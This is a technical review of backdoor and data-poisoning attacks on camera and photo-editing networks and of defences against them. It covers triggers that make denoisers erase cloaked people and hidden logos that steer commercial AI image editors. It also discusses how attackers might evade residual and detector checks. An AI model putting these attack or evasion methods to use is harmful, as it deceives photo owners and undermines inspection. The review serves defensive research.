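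The attacker might instead put the trigger in view of a second lens, if the phone uses that lens for a reference image. An attack like AdvSR, which responds to the subject itself, needs no separate trigger, although a subject that covers only a few pixels may be hard to recognise.

A maker that builds a zoom feature on a pretrained diffusion model also inherits any behavior the publisher trained into that model. The maker can investigate a suspicious picture only if the phone saves the blurry crop alongside the enhanced version. Saving the crop takes little storage for a phone photograph, and the crop would at least show whether a dark shape was really there.

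### Segmentation

Some camera software divides a picture into regions, such as sky, skin and grass, and adjusts each one differently. A segmentation network identifies the regions by giving every pixel a class. A backdoor can make the network give the wrong class to one kind of object.

*RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) tested eight such attacks on street scenes from the Cityscapes driving dataset. In five of them, the network labelled cars as road when the trigger was present. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images. DeepLabV3+ assigned the attacker's class to between 61% and 97% of the affected pixels, and SegFormer to between 26% and 95%. On another dataset, ADE20K, the attacks were too weak for a useful test of defences, so poisoning a segmentation network doesn't always work.

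Some segmentation attacks use triggers that should pass through a camera easily. One of the eight uses an ordinary object, such as a motorcycle, instead of an artificial pattern, and an ISP has to preserve ordinary objects for its images to be useful. Another lets the attacker choose which kind of object to mislabel by where they place the trigger.

A poisoned segmentation network would usually do little damage to a photograph. If it labels a face as grass, the software may sharpen the face too much or turn it slightly green. The damage is worse if another tool relies on the label. A portrait mode could blur a person labelled as background, and an automatic eraser could remove them. Segmentation errors are also common in networks that have not been poisoned, so a blurred ear would not look suspicious.

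Brosch and Maag also offer some evidence that these backdoors are easier to undo than backdoors that repaint a picture. The middle layers of a backdoored network often still contain evidence of a car when the last layer outputs "road". Their method, RePAIR, detects this disagreement and corrects the affected pixels without retraining the network. On Cityscapes, it reduced the attacks' success to at most 7.9% with DeepLabV3+ and 0.54% with SegFormer. It did less well on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, where 5% to 20% of affected pixels still had the wrong class.

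The four older defences in the comparison were less reliable. Pruning, which removes rarely used parts of the network, made almost no difference. Fine-tuning on clean data cut one attack on DeepLabV3+ from 97% to 12%, but across the eight attacks it roughly halved the network's average score on ordinary scenes. RePAIR's results don't apply directly to a denoiser, because a denoiser has no small set of classes to compare between layers.

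### Compression

JPEG contains no trained network, so data poisoning cannot plant a backdoor in it. But it can weaken backdoors in other models, because it discards the fine detail that many invisible triggers depend on. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* tested this by compressing every image, clean or poisoned, before training a classifier on it. After compression, a trigger called FTrojan, which hides in fine detail, worked only 12.5% of the time on one standard set of small images. WaNet, which slightly warps the image, still worked 78% of the time with the same classifier design but only 17% with another.

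The study describes two ways around the problem, both of which require the attacker to control how the poisoned files are compressed. Many formats let the compression software allocate more data to some regions of an image than to others. In the first method, the attacker allocates more data to the regions that contain the trigger's fine detail. This raised FTrojan's success rate from 12.5% to 95%, though in one test the files were about 31% larger than ordinary ones. Some of the attacks' success came from the uneven compression itself. When the researchers removed the original triggers but kept the uneven compression, the attacks still succeeded 41% to 48% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% with the triggers.

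The other method uses only the uneven compression. The attacker divides a picture into an invisible checkerboard and compresses alternate squares at slightly higher quality, and the classifier learns to respond to the pattern. In the main tests, where the attacker wanted a single label for every triggered image, this worked at least 99.9% of the time and added about 3% to the file size. It also worked with two conventional formats, JPEG 2000 and BPG. When the images were compressed again as JPEGs at the default quality, a coarse checkerboard still worked 96% of the time, while FTrojan's success rate fell to 18% even with its detail protected. At low JPEG quality, the checkerboard's success rate dropped to 80%.

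Compression protects only the networks that come after it. In a camera, the denoiser and the RAW converter normally work on uncompressed data, so a cloak or a coloured square reaches them before compression can weaken it. The results matter more for software that opens saved files and for poisoned datasets that arrive as JPEGs. They also suggest that an attacker who controlled the camera's compression software could add a checkerboard to every saved photograph to trigger a backdoor in another program. The test images were only 64 pixels wide, so it is uncertain how well this would work on full-size photographs.

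A learned codec replaces the hand-written compression rules with one network that encodes the picture and another that decodes it. The study used several learned codecs to carry triggers, but the backdoor was always in the classifier. A backdoor in the codec could be more serious because the camera normally keeps only the compressed file. If the encoder left a person out, no later decoder could recover them. A backdoored decoder would do less lasting harm, since someone could open the same file with a clean decoder.

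A learned codec's encoder and decoder have to match, so manufacturers would probably share published weights instead of each training their own. One corrupted set could then affect many brands, but more people would also have a reason to inspect it. When the compressed file is large, the codec has little room to add detail that wasn't in the scene. At very low file sizes it may have to generate texture, which makes a false detail easier to explain away as an effect of compression.

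### Editing saved photographs

Generative editors can change a picture more than any other stage, because they process the whole image and users ask them to add, remove and replace things. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, lists five possible results of a trigger: a fixed picture, a pattern stamped on the output, an added object, a replaced object, or a change of style. Many of the attacks it covers put the trigger in the user's text instruction. An editor that accepts written instructions could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, which doesn't require the camera to capture a trigger.

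Triggers in the photograph itself can be almost invisible. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, retrained InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits photographs according to written instructions. Their trigger was a watermark, a faint pattern that another network adds to an image to carry a hidden message. The retrained model edited ordinary photographs as instructed but produced a fixed picture from any watermarked one.

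With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 95.6% of the time with the StegaStamp watermark as the trigger, 89.4% with RoSteALS and 55.2% with VINE. VINE, the least effective trigger, is also the best hidden because it changes the photograph least. The table gives the success rates for StegaStamp and RoSteALS after common changes to the watermarked photograph.

| Change before editing | StegaStamp | RoSteALS |
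|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 89.4% |
| Erasing part of the image | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| JPEG compression | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Added noise | 81.6% | 61.8% |
| Brightness | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| Contrast | 68.1% | 75.6% |
| Blur | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Cropping and resizing | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Rotation | 1.9% | 0.6% |

JPEG compression barely weakened the attack, but cropping and rotation almost completely stopped it. People often crop and straighten photographs before doing anything else, so an attacker could not rely on the watermark reaching the editor.

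Chen and colleagues changed the loss function as well as poisoning the training data, although they describe this as a data poisoning attack. With the model's ordinary loss, success fell to 62% for StegaStamp and 34% for RoSteALS, and false activations rose to 11% and 30%. An attacker who can only contribute images would therefore have a much less reliable backdoor than the one measured in the headline figures.

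An attacker may not need a backdoor in the editor or anywhere else in the camera. Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, hid logos in pictures and gave them to unmodified commercial editing models. The pixels in each logo differed from their surroundings by only two brightness levels. When a user asked the editor to add a car to a picture with a hidden Mercedes-Benz logo, the new car sometimes had that logo on it. The editor apparently treated the faint logo as part of the user's request.

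Across six logos, the hidden logo appeared in 52% of edits with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37% with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, compared with about 3% when the pictures had no hidden logo. The researchers had chosen instructions that suited each logo. In an earlier test, the Mercedes-Benz logo appeared in 45% of edits that added a car but only 4% of edits that added a bag. The researchers also built an image generator that adds the logos by itself, and a logo appeared in 32% of edits to its pictures.

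All the starting pictures came from an image generator prompted for large, plain backgrounds. The attack succeeded much less often when a picture's entropy, a measure of how varied its colours are, rose above 3. Most ordinary photographs would score well above 3 on the usual scale of 0 to 8. A photograph of a clear sky or a blank wall might still work, but grain and texture would protect many others.

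Sun and colleagues stopped the logo in about 90% of cases by regenerating the background of each picture before editing. This method suits an advertisement better than a photograph of a real event, because it replaces the real background with an invented one.

Editing has a safeguard that the earlier stages often lack, because many photo apps keep the original file and the owner can compare it with the edited version. This comparison helps only if the original is accurate, and people who receive just the edited copy can't make it.

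### Comparing the stages

The ranking below is an inference, because the studies tested different stages with different attackers, triggers and measures of success. The 83% success rate for the sensor-link attack is the share of traffic signs given the wrong label, while the 95.6% for the editing attack is the share of edits that produced a predetermined picture. These rates measure different things, so they don't show which stage is more dangerous. The entries for learned compression are based on how codecs work rather than on tests of backdoored codecs.

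RAW-to-colour conversion is the most exposed stage because a physical trigger reaches it directly and its output may be the only image kept. This ranking assumes a manufacturer, probably of security cameras, that buys the conversion network and discards the RAW data. For a phone maker that trains its own converter on its own photographs, zoom and editing are more exposed, especially if they use pretrained models from elsewhere. Editing ranks lower than it otherwise would because apps usually keep the original image.

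| Stage | Outside data or weights | May invent content | View of the image | Triggers that can reach it | Earlier image kept | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-to-colour conversion | Yes, if the maker buys the network | Only missing colours, but errors are hard to spot | Usually wide | Physical objects, sensor-link marks | Rarely in security cameras | Highest |
| Generative zoom | Likely if built on a pretrained model | Yes | The whole crop | Coarse physical patterns, perhaps through a second lens | Depends on the phone | High |
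| RAW denoising | Yes, if the maker buys the network | No | Narrow or wide, depending on the design | Physical objects, sensor-link marks, perhaps sensor defects | Rarely in security cameras | High; lower with a narrow view |
| Generative editing | Likely if built on a pretrained model | Yes | The whole image | Text, watermarks, faint logos | Usually | Medium to high |
| Learned compression | Likely, through shared weights | Some texture in very small files | Usually wide | Whatever survives the ISP | Rarely | Medium, where cameras use it |
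| Segmentation | Likely, through public datasets | No | Usually wide | Ordinary objects, printed patterns | Depends on the app | Low, unless an eraser or blur tool uses the result |
| Sensor link | No network to train | No | Not applicable | The link itself can supply one | No earlier image exists | Low; requires physical access |

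## Checking training images for tampering

A camera maker that trains its own network on images from outside the company can inspect them before training. Training pairs are easier to inspect than most data because the input and the target should show the same scene. If an attacker has removed a person from the target, the person is still in the input, so someone who compares the two images can see the change even though the target looks ordinary on its own.

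### Subtracting the target from the input

A program can make this comparison by degrading the clean target in the same way as the input and subtracting one from the other. Write $A$ for the degradation, such as shrinking the image to a quarter of its width and height. The residual is

$$r = x - A(y)$$

In super-resolution, the residual of a clean pair is almost zero. In denoising, nobody can predict the individual grains of noise, so $A$ leaves the target unchanged and the residual of a clean pair is just the noise.

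The cloak attack by Zhu and colleagues leaves an obvious mark. They paste a cut-out of the cloaked figure, $t$, into the input and give it the same noise, $n$, as the rest of the photograph. With $m$ again equal to 1 on the cloak and 0 elsewhere, the residual of a poisoned pair is

$$r = n + m\,(t-y)$$

Subtracting the background leaves only noise outside the cloak. Inside the cloak, it also leaves the difference between the fabric and the background, so the residual shows a person-shaped patch. The matching noise doesn't hide the figure from subtraction. Neither does using a network to fill in the target, since a generated wall differs from the fabric about as much as the real wall does.

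The table shows the size of the tampering in each kind of pair, excluding noise. Each size is a typical pixel error, converted from a published PSNR score. Guo, Wen and colleagues compared the replaced and faintly altered targets with the original photographs, and Zhu and colleagues compared the cloak with the background it covered.

| Training pair | What the residual shows | Size of the tampering |
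|---|---|---|
| Clean | Noise without any shapes | None |
| Replaced target | Two unrelated pictures mixed together | About 139 levels |
| Erased person | Noise and a person-shaped patch | About 99 levels inside the patch |
| Faintly altered target | Noise and faint traces of another picture | About 9 levels |

Replaced targets are even easier to find by searching for duplicates. In the attack by Yang and colleagues, every poisoned pair has the same target, so at a 10% poisoning rate the dataset contains about 1,200 copies of one picture, each paired with a different input. The residual also reveals these pairs because the low-resolution input still shows the original scene, so nobody has to examine the reference images that carry the trigger.

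None of these researchers tested the residual as a defence, so the case for this check is so far based only on arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues tested only the finished network and its output. Guo, Wen and colleagues say that data cleaning can catch visibly replaced targets, but they don't measure how often it does.

### A worked example

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 25 levels, as in the denoising benchmark, and the cloak is 40 levels brighter than the wall behind it. A single pixel of the cloak then differs from the wall by only 1.6 standard deviations, which is not unusual in a noisy photograph.

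Averaging makes the cloak much easier to see. A block of 16 by 16 pixels contains 256 pixels, so the standard error of its average is

$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{256}} \approx 1.6$$

The cloak still shifts the average by 40 levels, which is now about 25 standard errors.

False alarms would be rare. A dataset of 10,000 images, each 1,024 pixels square, has about 41 million blocks. If the program flags any block whose average is more than six standard errors (about 9 levels) from zero, it will probably not flag any clean blocks in the dataset by chance.

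In real images, a patterned fabric might have light and dark patches that average out to the brightness of the wall, so the program should also measure how much the residual varies within each block. If the fabric alternates between 40 levels brighter than the wall and 40 levels darker, the variance increases from 625 to 2,225, a rise of about 29 standard errors.

The limits of the brightness scale also distort the residual. Noise can't push a black pixel below zero, so only the upward half of the noise remains in a black area, and the average residual there is about 10 levels. A program that ignored this would flag every dark area as tampered.

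If the noise is artificial, the maker can go further by discarding the supplied inputs, adding its own noise to the targets, and training on the new pairs. This removes any trigger in the old inputs, and the new inputs match their targets even if an attacker has altered those targets. The same approach works for super-resolution if the maker shrinks the images itself.

The residual check therefore matters most for datasets that the maker can't recreate, such as pairs of real photographs, but it also works worst on them.

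### Clean pairs that don't match

No known formula turns the Zurich dataset's phone RAW images into its DSLR pictures, because the two cameras have different lenses, colours and positions. The maker could train a network to estimate the conversion, but judging by Zhu and colleagues' clean networks, its estimates would still typically be off by about 24 levels.

Averaging would remove little of this error, because a colour mismatch shifts a whole area in the same direction, whereas noise averages out because it is independent from pixel to pixel. In the worst case, the error of the block's average stays at 24 levels, so a cloak 40 levels from its background stands out by only 1.7 standard errors instead of 25.

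Misalignment produces false alarms along edges. If the target is shifted sideways by two pixels and a block contains a vertical edge between areas that differ by 100 levels, 32 of the block's 256 pixels will be wrong. This moves the block's average by 12.5 levels, or eight standard errors in the earlier example. Aligning the pictures more carefully and matching their colours first would help with both problems.

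It may be simpler to compare what the pictures contain. Zhu and colleagues' video test showed that an object detector can recognise a person wearing the cloak. A maker could therefore run a detector on a rough colour version of each input and on its target, then flag any pair in which a person appears only in the input. This check tolerates small shifts and colour differences, but it works only for kinds of object that the detector has been trained to recognise.

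A pair that nobody tampered with can fail this test if the two cameras took their pictures at slightly different times and someone walked through the scene in between. The maker should probably discard such a pair anyway, because it trains the network to erase people.

Haze is also difficult because it can change brightness more than tampering does. A common model of haze mixes each surface's true brightness with the brightness of the haze, using more haze for distant surfaces. If a wall with a brightness of 60 is half hidden by haze with a brightness of 220, it appears at 140. This legitimate change of 80 levels is twice as large as the cloak's in the worked example. A person has a sharp outline, whereas haze usually varies smoothly across a surface, but haze also changes abruptly where a near object overlaps a distant one. If the dataset's creator added the haze artificially and published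 the settings, the maker can remove the problem by applying the same haze to the target.

Rain is easier to handle, as long as the streaks are narrow. Taking the median of a block instead of its average filters out streaks that cover less than half of the block, but heavy rain may cover more.

### Faintly altered targets

Guo, Wen and colleagues present BadSR's faint changes as protection against data cleaning. They tested four limits on how much each target could change. The loosest allowed a typical change of about 26 levels and gave an attack success rate of 88.9%. The strictest allowed about 9 levels, the faintest they tested, and still gave 85.7%, so an attacker gains very little from a more visible change.

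If someone altered denoising targets by 9 levels, the noise would mostly hide the change. In a single block, the extra variance is only about 1.5 standard errors, which often happens by chance. Over a whole image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size that Guo, Wen and colleagues used, it is about 12 standard errors. But the apparent noise rises only from 25 to 26.6 levels, so the maker would notice only if it knew the true noise level very accurately. Such accuracy is realistic for artificial noise but not for photographs taken in different light.

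BadSR, however, attacks super-resolution, where there is usually no noise to hide the changes. If the maker knows exactly how the dataset's creator shrank the images, it can shrink each high-resolution target the same way and subtract the low-resolution input. For a clean pair, the difference should be no more than rounding error, about half a level. An altered target should leave a larger difference, unless all the changes vanish in the shrinking. The trigger in the low-resolution input adds to that difference. This check may therefore catch BadSR's images even if they fool a person who looks at them one at a time.

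An attacker who expected the check could evade it by changing only fine detail that shrinking removes. Shrinking turns sixteen target pixels into one input pixel, so targets with quite different fine detail can have the same small version, and such changes would leave no residual. It is an open question whether BadSR would still work under this restriction.

### Methods made for classifiers

Most research on finding poisoned data concerns classifiers and relies on statistical patterns instead of comparing pairs. Tran, Li and Madry introduced one of the best-known methods in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The auditor trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the numbers that one of its later layers produces for each image, called features. For each label, the auditor finds the direction in which the features vary most, removes the images that lie furthest along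 it, and retrains the classifier on the rest.

This works when the poisoned images form a distinct group within a label. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the label's images and their average is a distance $\Delta$ from that of the clean ones, they add

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2$$

to the variance in that direction. When 5% of the images are poisoned, the added variance exceeds the ordinary variance once the groups are about 4.6 standard deviations apart. At 0.2%, they have to be about 22 standard deviations apart.

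On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 images per label, 250 poisoned examples were enough to make a classifier mislabel more than 90% of triggered images. After the method removed the suspicious examples, the error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

The method does much worse when the poisoned images have features like those of the clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on groups of about 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which label to search and had the method flag 135 images. In most tests, all 135 were clean. In its best test, the method found almost half of the poisoned images.

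Activation clustering uses the same features to split each label's images into two groups, and treats a small, compact group as suspicious. It assumes that the model assigns poisoned images their label for a different reason than clean ones. For example, the model may label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because it has a sticker on it.

Both methods need labels, and a restoration dataset has none. Jiang and colleagues say that spectral signatures and similar defences are "not directly applicable" to networks that output images. They adapted one classifier defence, STRIP, but used it to check images given to a trained network, not training data. Guo, Wen and colleagues call defences for super-resolution underexplored. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, but still one label at a time. Giving every image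 in a restoration dataset the same label would work poorly, because the differences between scenes, such as a beach and a street at night, would probably obscure any difference due to poisoning.

Influence estimates don't need labels. They start from a known failure and look for the training examples that caused it. Suppose the maker has found an input for which the network produces a wrong picture. Write $L(s)$ for the loss on that input with the wrong picture as its target, and $L(z)$ for the loss on a training pair $z$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the pair changes $L(s)$ by approximately

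$$-\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(s)$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction of the network's weights in which a loss rises fastest. If the dot product is large and positive, training on that pair pushed the network towards the wrong picture. The maker can rank all the pairs by this number and inspect those at the top.

This method could work for a denoiser as well as a classifier, but the maker can only use it after a failure, and a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one until somebody uses the trigger. It would be more useful for finding out who supplied the poisoned pairs after an attack than for preventing one.

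BadSR might be easier to find with gradients alone. Guo, Wen and colleagues select poisoned pairs with large gradients because these affect the network most. An auditor can calculate the same gradients without knowing the trigger. Untampered photographs with unusual textures would also have large gradients and cause false alarms, and nobody seems to have measured how many.

### Signs that appear during training

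Poisoned examples often have an unusually low loss early in training, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). For example, a classifier learns to link an attacker's checkerboard pattern to the label "dog" faster than it learns what dogs look like. Some defences set aside the examples that the network learns first and later train it to forget them.

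The training pairs for a removal backdoor are probably harder to learn than ordinary ones. The input doesn't show what was behind the person, so the network keeps making much larger errors there than in ordinary denoising. A defence that looked for easy examples would miss these pairs and might throw out photographs of clear sky instead. A maker could look for pairs with a large, compact area of error that persists through training. This check would work less well if the attacker used a network to fill in the targets, since those targets are easier to learn.

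*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) shows that filtering can work without class labels, at least for models that match images to captions. The researchers gave each example in a poisoned web dataset an outlier score, removed the most unusual 10% and retrained the model from scratch. This hardly affected the model's ordinary performance. When the trigger was a patch, removing 1% was enough to stop the backdoor.

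Web images are easy to replace, so a false alarm does little harm. A camera maker that photographed every training pair itself would be less willing to discard a tenth of them. But such a maker already has images it trusts, and it might be able to use them to check the rest. *SAGE* (2026) takes a similar approach, cleaning poisoned data by its similarity to verified examples.

### Finding poisoned data for diffusion models

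The diffusion models used for zoom and editing often learn from captioned images, so there may be no pair of input and target images to subtract. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) added a trigger to 1% to 10% of the images in three datasets and gave those images a wrong caption. They then ran three detectors on the training images and on images generated by the poisoned models.

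AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned image a higher score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the range of reported AUROC values over all the datasets, triggers and poisoning rates.

| Detector | Training images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation | 0.55–0.97 | 0.58–0.98 |
| STRIP | 0.69–0.93 | 0.72–0.99 |
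| FCT | 0.68–0.93 | 0.71–0.95 |

The detectors did better on the generated images in every comparison, because the trigger appeared in a larger share of them than of the training images. In one test, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training images and gave them all the same caption. With ten classes of roughly equal size, about half of the training images with that caption would have contained the trigger, compared with 73% of the images generated from it. Finding triggers in generated images shows the auditor what pattern to search for, but doesn't identify the poisoned training images.

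Results depended heavily on the trigger. On one dataset, Cognitive Distillation scored at least 0.95 with one trigger and at most 0.58 with the other, which is little better than guessing. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which result to expect.

An auditor also can't tell much from AUROC about how many false alarms to expect, and Pan and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a dataset of 10,000 images with 100 poisoned, it flags 90 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. If only 20 are poisoned, it flags 18 poisoned images and 499 clean ones, so only about one in 29 flagged images is poisoned.

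Such low rates may be enough for an attack. *TooBad* (2026) reports a diffusion backdoor that succeeded 68% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.2% and 93% at 1%, where the older attacks in its comparison never succeeded.

Pan and colleagues also tried replacing the training data instead of filtering it. They trained a classifier on images generated by the poisoned diffusion model. In one test with 1% poisoning, this cut the attack's success rate from 87% to under 1%, but at 5% poisoning the attack still succeeded 56% of the time. The method is a poor fit for camera networks because every target image would be generated by a model.

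No published study appears to give detection and false-alarm rates for filtering a poisoned restoration dataset. Zhu and colleagues have released their code and data, so their cloak pairs would be a good place to start.

### When the maker never sees the data

A maker cannot check training images it never receives. The attacker in Jiang and colleagues' study supplies only a finished network, as does the main attacker in Zhu and colleagues' study. The five earlier diffusion backdoors that Pan and colleagues list all require the attacker to change the training objective, and an attacker who can do that can usually keep the training images private too.

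A maker's contract could require the supplier to hand over its training data, but a dishonest supplier could provide a clean dataset after training on a different one. The maker could protect itself by checking the dataset and training its own network on it, though it would then be doing the work it had paid the supplier to do. If it can't afford that, it has to look for a backdoor in the supplier's network.

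## Testing, repairing and hardening a trained network

A camera maker that tests a supplier's network on standard pictures will probably miss a backdoor, because the pictures don't contain the trigger. Zhu and colleagues tested their denoisers on CBSD68, a benchmark of 68 ordinary photographs. Nobody in them wears the cloak that acts as the trigger, so the backdoor stayed inactive and picture quality hardly changed. A larger set of ordinary photographs would give a more precise score but wouldn't activate the backdoor either.

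Trying random patterns is a hopeless way to find the trigger. The square that makes the network miss stop signs is 16 pixels wide and has 768 colour values, each between 0 and 255, which allows about $10^{1849}$ different squares. The network may also respond to many near copies of that square, but these are still a tiny fraction of the total.

Better test pictures would catch some attacks, such as AdvSR. This attack makes a classifier mislabel war planes without any trigger, so a maker who tested the altered network on pictures of war planes, using that classifier, would see the wrong labels. But the maker would have to think to include war planes in the test, and a different classifier might not make the same mistake.

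### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger by optimisation instead of guessing. The tester starts with a random patch, measures how close it brings the network to misbehaving, and repeatedly adjusts the patch to bring the network closer. This works like training, except that the patch changes and the network's weights stay fixed. The tester needs the weights to calculate each adjustment.

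For each label a classifier can give, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to almost any picture. Suppose a clean classifier needs a patch of about 100 pixels to label almost any picture "dog", because the patch has to outweigh everything else in view. If the classifier has a backdoor for "dog", 12 pixels might be enough. An unusually small patch for one label therefore suggests that an attacker planted a backdoor for that label.

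A denoiser has no list of labels to go through. Its attacker could have chosen any output, so the tester has to guess what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Zhu and colleagues search for a patch that the network replaces with the background behind it. Write $p$ for the patch and $m$ for a mask that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. Measured as an absolute difference, the search is

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,m}\; m\,\big|f_\theta\big(x(1-m)+p\,m\big)-y\big|$$

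The tester pastes the patch at a random place in a noisy photograph $x$, runs the network, and compares the output there with the clean target $y$.

A clean denoiser keeps the patch in the picture, so the error should stay large. The best patch is then a compromise colour such as mid-grey. If background brightness were spread evenly from 0 to 255, a grey patch would typically be wrong by about 74 levels, while the cloak networks' fills were typically wrong by about 35. Real backgrounds vary less, which narrows the gap, but the search should still reach a lower error in a backdoored network than in a clean one.

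The researchers tried this with a 100-by-100-pixel patch and about 100 trusted images. They tested clean versions of U-Net and Restormer and four kinds of backdoor: the cloak and the stop-sign square, each with and without the extra losses that make the fill realistic. In most cases, the backdoored networks reached clearly lower losses than the clean ones.

According to the paper, the method detects all four variants, but the paper's results support this only for U-Net, not for Restormer. The search never recovered the trigger from the Restormer that had learned the stop-sign backdoor with the extra losses. It did recover the trigger from the Restormer trained without those losses, but so suddenly that a tester who stopped too early would have called the network clean. The network that escaped detection also produced the most realistic fills of the four stop-sign networks, with an FID of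 1.1 against 2.7 to 8.3 for the others.

The stop-sign backdoor probably gives the search less guidance. Any part of the cloak's repeated pattern may make the network fill in a few pixels, so the search can improve the patch gradually. The stop-sign backdoor requires a sign and a square together, and the network was trained to leave signs without squares unchanged. A partly correct patch may therefore reduce the loss very little. This would explain the abrupt success, but not why U-Net was easier to search.

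A maker would also need to know how low a loss is suspicious. The paper shows loss curves but gives no cut-off, and two clean networks are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The maker could train its own clean networks of the same design on public data to measure how far the loss falls without a backdoor. For that purpose, they wouldn't have to match the supplier's picture quality.

This search would probably miss a replacement backdoor, whose output is unrelated to the background. To find one, the tester might look for a faint pattern that makes the outputs for many different photographs look alike. Jiang and colleagues did not try such a search on their I2I backdoor. It might flag clean networks too, because their method of choosing triggers finds faint patterns that push even a clean network's output towards a chosen picture. The tester would have to decide how strong a push counts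 as a backdoor.

### Repairing a backdoored network

A maker who finds or suspects a backdoor may want to remove it and keep the network. The simplest repair is to fine-tune the network on clean images. Because these images don't contain the trigger, fine-tuning doesn't directly correct the network's response to it. The backdoor weakens only if it depends on weights that fine-tuning happens to change.

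Pruning removes parts of the network that are almost inactive on clean images, on the theory that some of them serve only the backdoor. Fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning to restore the quality lost in pruning. The table compares the results. An epoch is one pass through the clean images.

| Backdoor | Network | Repair | Clean images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak | U-Net | Fine-tuning, 40 epochs | About 1,000 | Steadily weaker |
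| Cloak | Restormer | Fine-tuning, 40 epochs | About 1,000 | Hardly changed |
| Cloak | U-Net | Pruning 90% of one layer, then fine-tuning for 40 epochs | About 1,000 | Removed, with a small loss of quality |
| Cloak | Restormer | Pruning up to 90% of one part, with fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Not removed |
| Fixed picture (I2I) | Five denoisers | Fine-tuning, 50 epochs | 10% of the training set | Output still matched the attacker's picture, with SSIM of at least 0.998 |

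In the I2I tests, fine-tuning sometimes improved the backdoored network's output on ordinary photographs. SCUNet's SSIM on these rose from 0.8753 to 0.8851, slightly above the clean network's 0.8839, while its match with the attacker's picture fell only from 0.9986 to 0.9980. A maker who fine-tuned this network would have removed the small loss of quality that might have aroused suspicion while leaving the backdoor in place.

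However, this was a fairly light repair. Judging by its name, the Color400 training set has 400 pictures, so 10% would be 40. If each epoch used every picture once, the network processed 2,000 pictures during fine-tuning, counting repeats, compared with 40,000 for the cloak networks. The I2I backdoor might weaken with longer training or a larger clean set.

Architecture clearly matters for the cloak, since the same fine-tuning weakened it in U-Net and barely affected it in Restormer. But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the I2I backdoor survived in DPIR, whose denoiser is a form of U-Net. The type of attack probably also matters. To erase a person, the network has to recognise folded fabric, trace an outline and generate a background, and fairly small changes to the weights could disrupt any of these steps. The I2I network only has to produce one stored picture, and Jiang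 and colleagues calculated the trigger to suit the network. Separating the two explanations would require testing both attacks with the same repair on the same networks.

Zhu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer of U-Net but the feed-forward part of Restormer's final decoder block, so their comparison is weaker evidence about architecture than it seems. They conclude that pruning has limits for transformers, the family of designs that includes Restormer, but pruning a different part of Restormer might have worked better.

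A study of two backdoored diffusion models suggests why the choice of layer could matter. Lin and colleagues measured how differently individual neurons responded to triggered and ordinary inputs. In an image generator that takes no text, a few neurons in the convolutional layers responded much more strongly to the trigger early in the generation process. In a text-to-image model, the differences were spread more evenly across the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Pruning can remove a small group of neurons, but there is no obvious group to remove when the whole layer takes part. The two models also had different attacks, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the type of layer matters.

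A maker should judge a repair by whether the missing person reappears. Reducing the quality of the fill isn't enough, because even a blurred fill can hide the person from an object detector. The paper describes a steady decline in attack performance when U-Net is fine-tuned, but doesn't report how often a detector could find the person again.

The maker could also discard the supplier's weights and train a new network to imitate the old one's output on the maker's own photographs. If none of these photographs contains the trigger, the backdoor's output never appears in the training data, so the new network cannot copy it. This would not remove an attack like AdvSR if the photographs included war planes. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested this method as a repair.

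### Finding backdoors in diffusion models

Zoom and editing tools may use diffusion models, which need different tests. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many steps, each time predicting the noise in the current image and removing some of it. Lin and colleagues say defences made for classifiers can't be applied directly to these models, partly because a backdoor in a diffusion model can cause so many kinds of result.

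Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look for backdoors in the sequence of noise predictions. In their tests, the predictions changed smoothly from one step to the next for ordinary requests. When a request contained the trigger, the change between neighbouring steps jumped at certain points, as the model turned towards the attacker's picture. Write $\hat\epsilon_t$ for the noise prediction at step $t$. The method, called TNC-Detect after "temporal noise consistency", calculates

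$$d_t = \text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big)$$

and flags a request if at any monitored step

$$d_t > \mu_t + k_t\,\sigma_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $d_t$ for 500 clean requests. The multiplier $k_t$ varies from 2.5 to 6, and is higher at steps where clean requests vary little. A fixed limit causes false alarms because the method checks so many steps. With 30 independent checks at three standard deviations, about 4% of clean requests would exceed the limit by chance, assuming a normal distribution.

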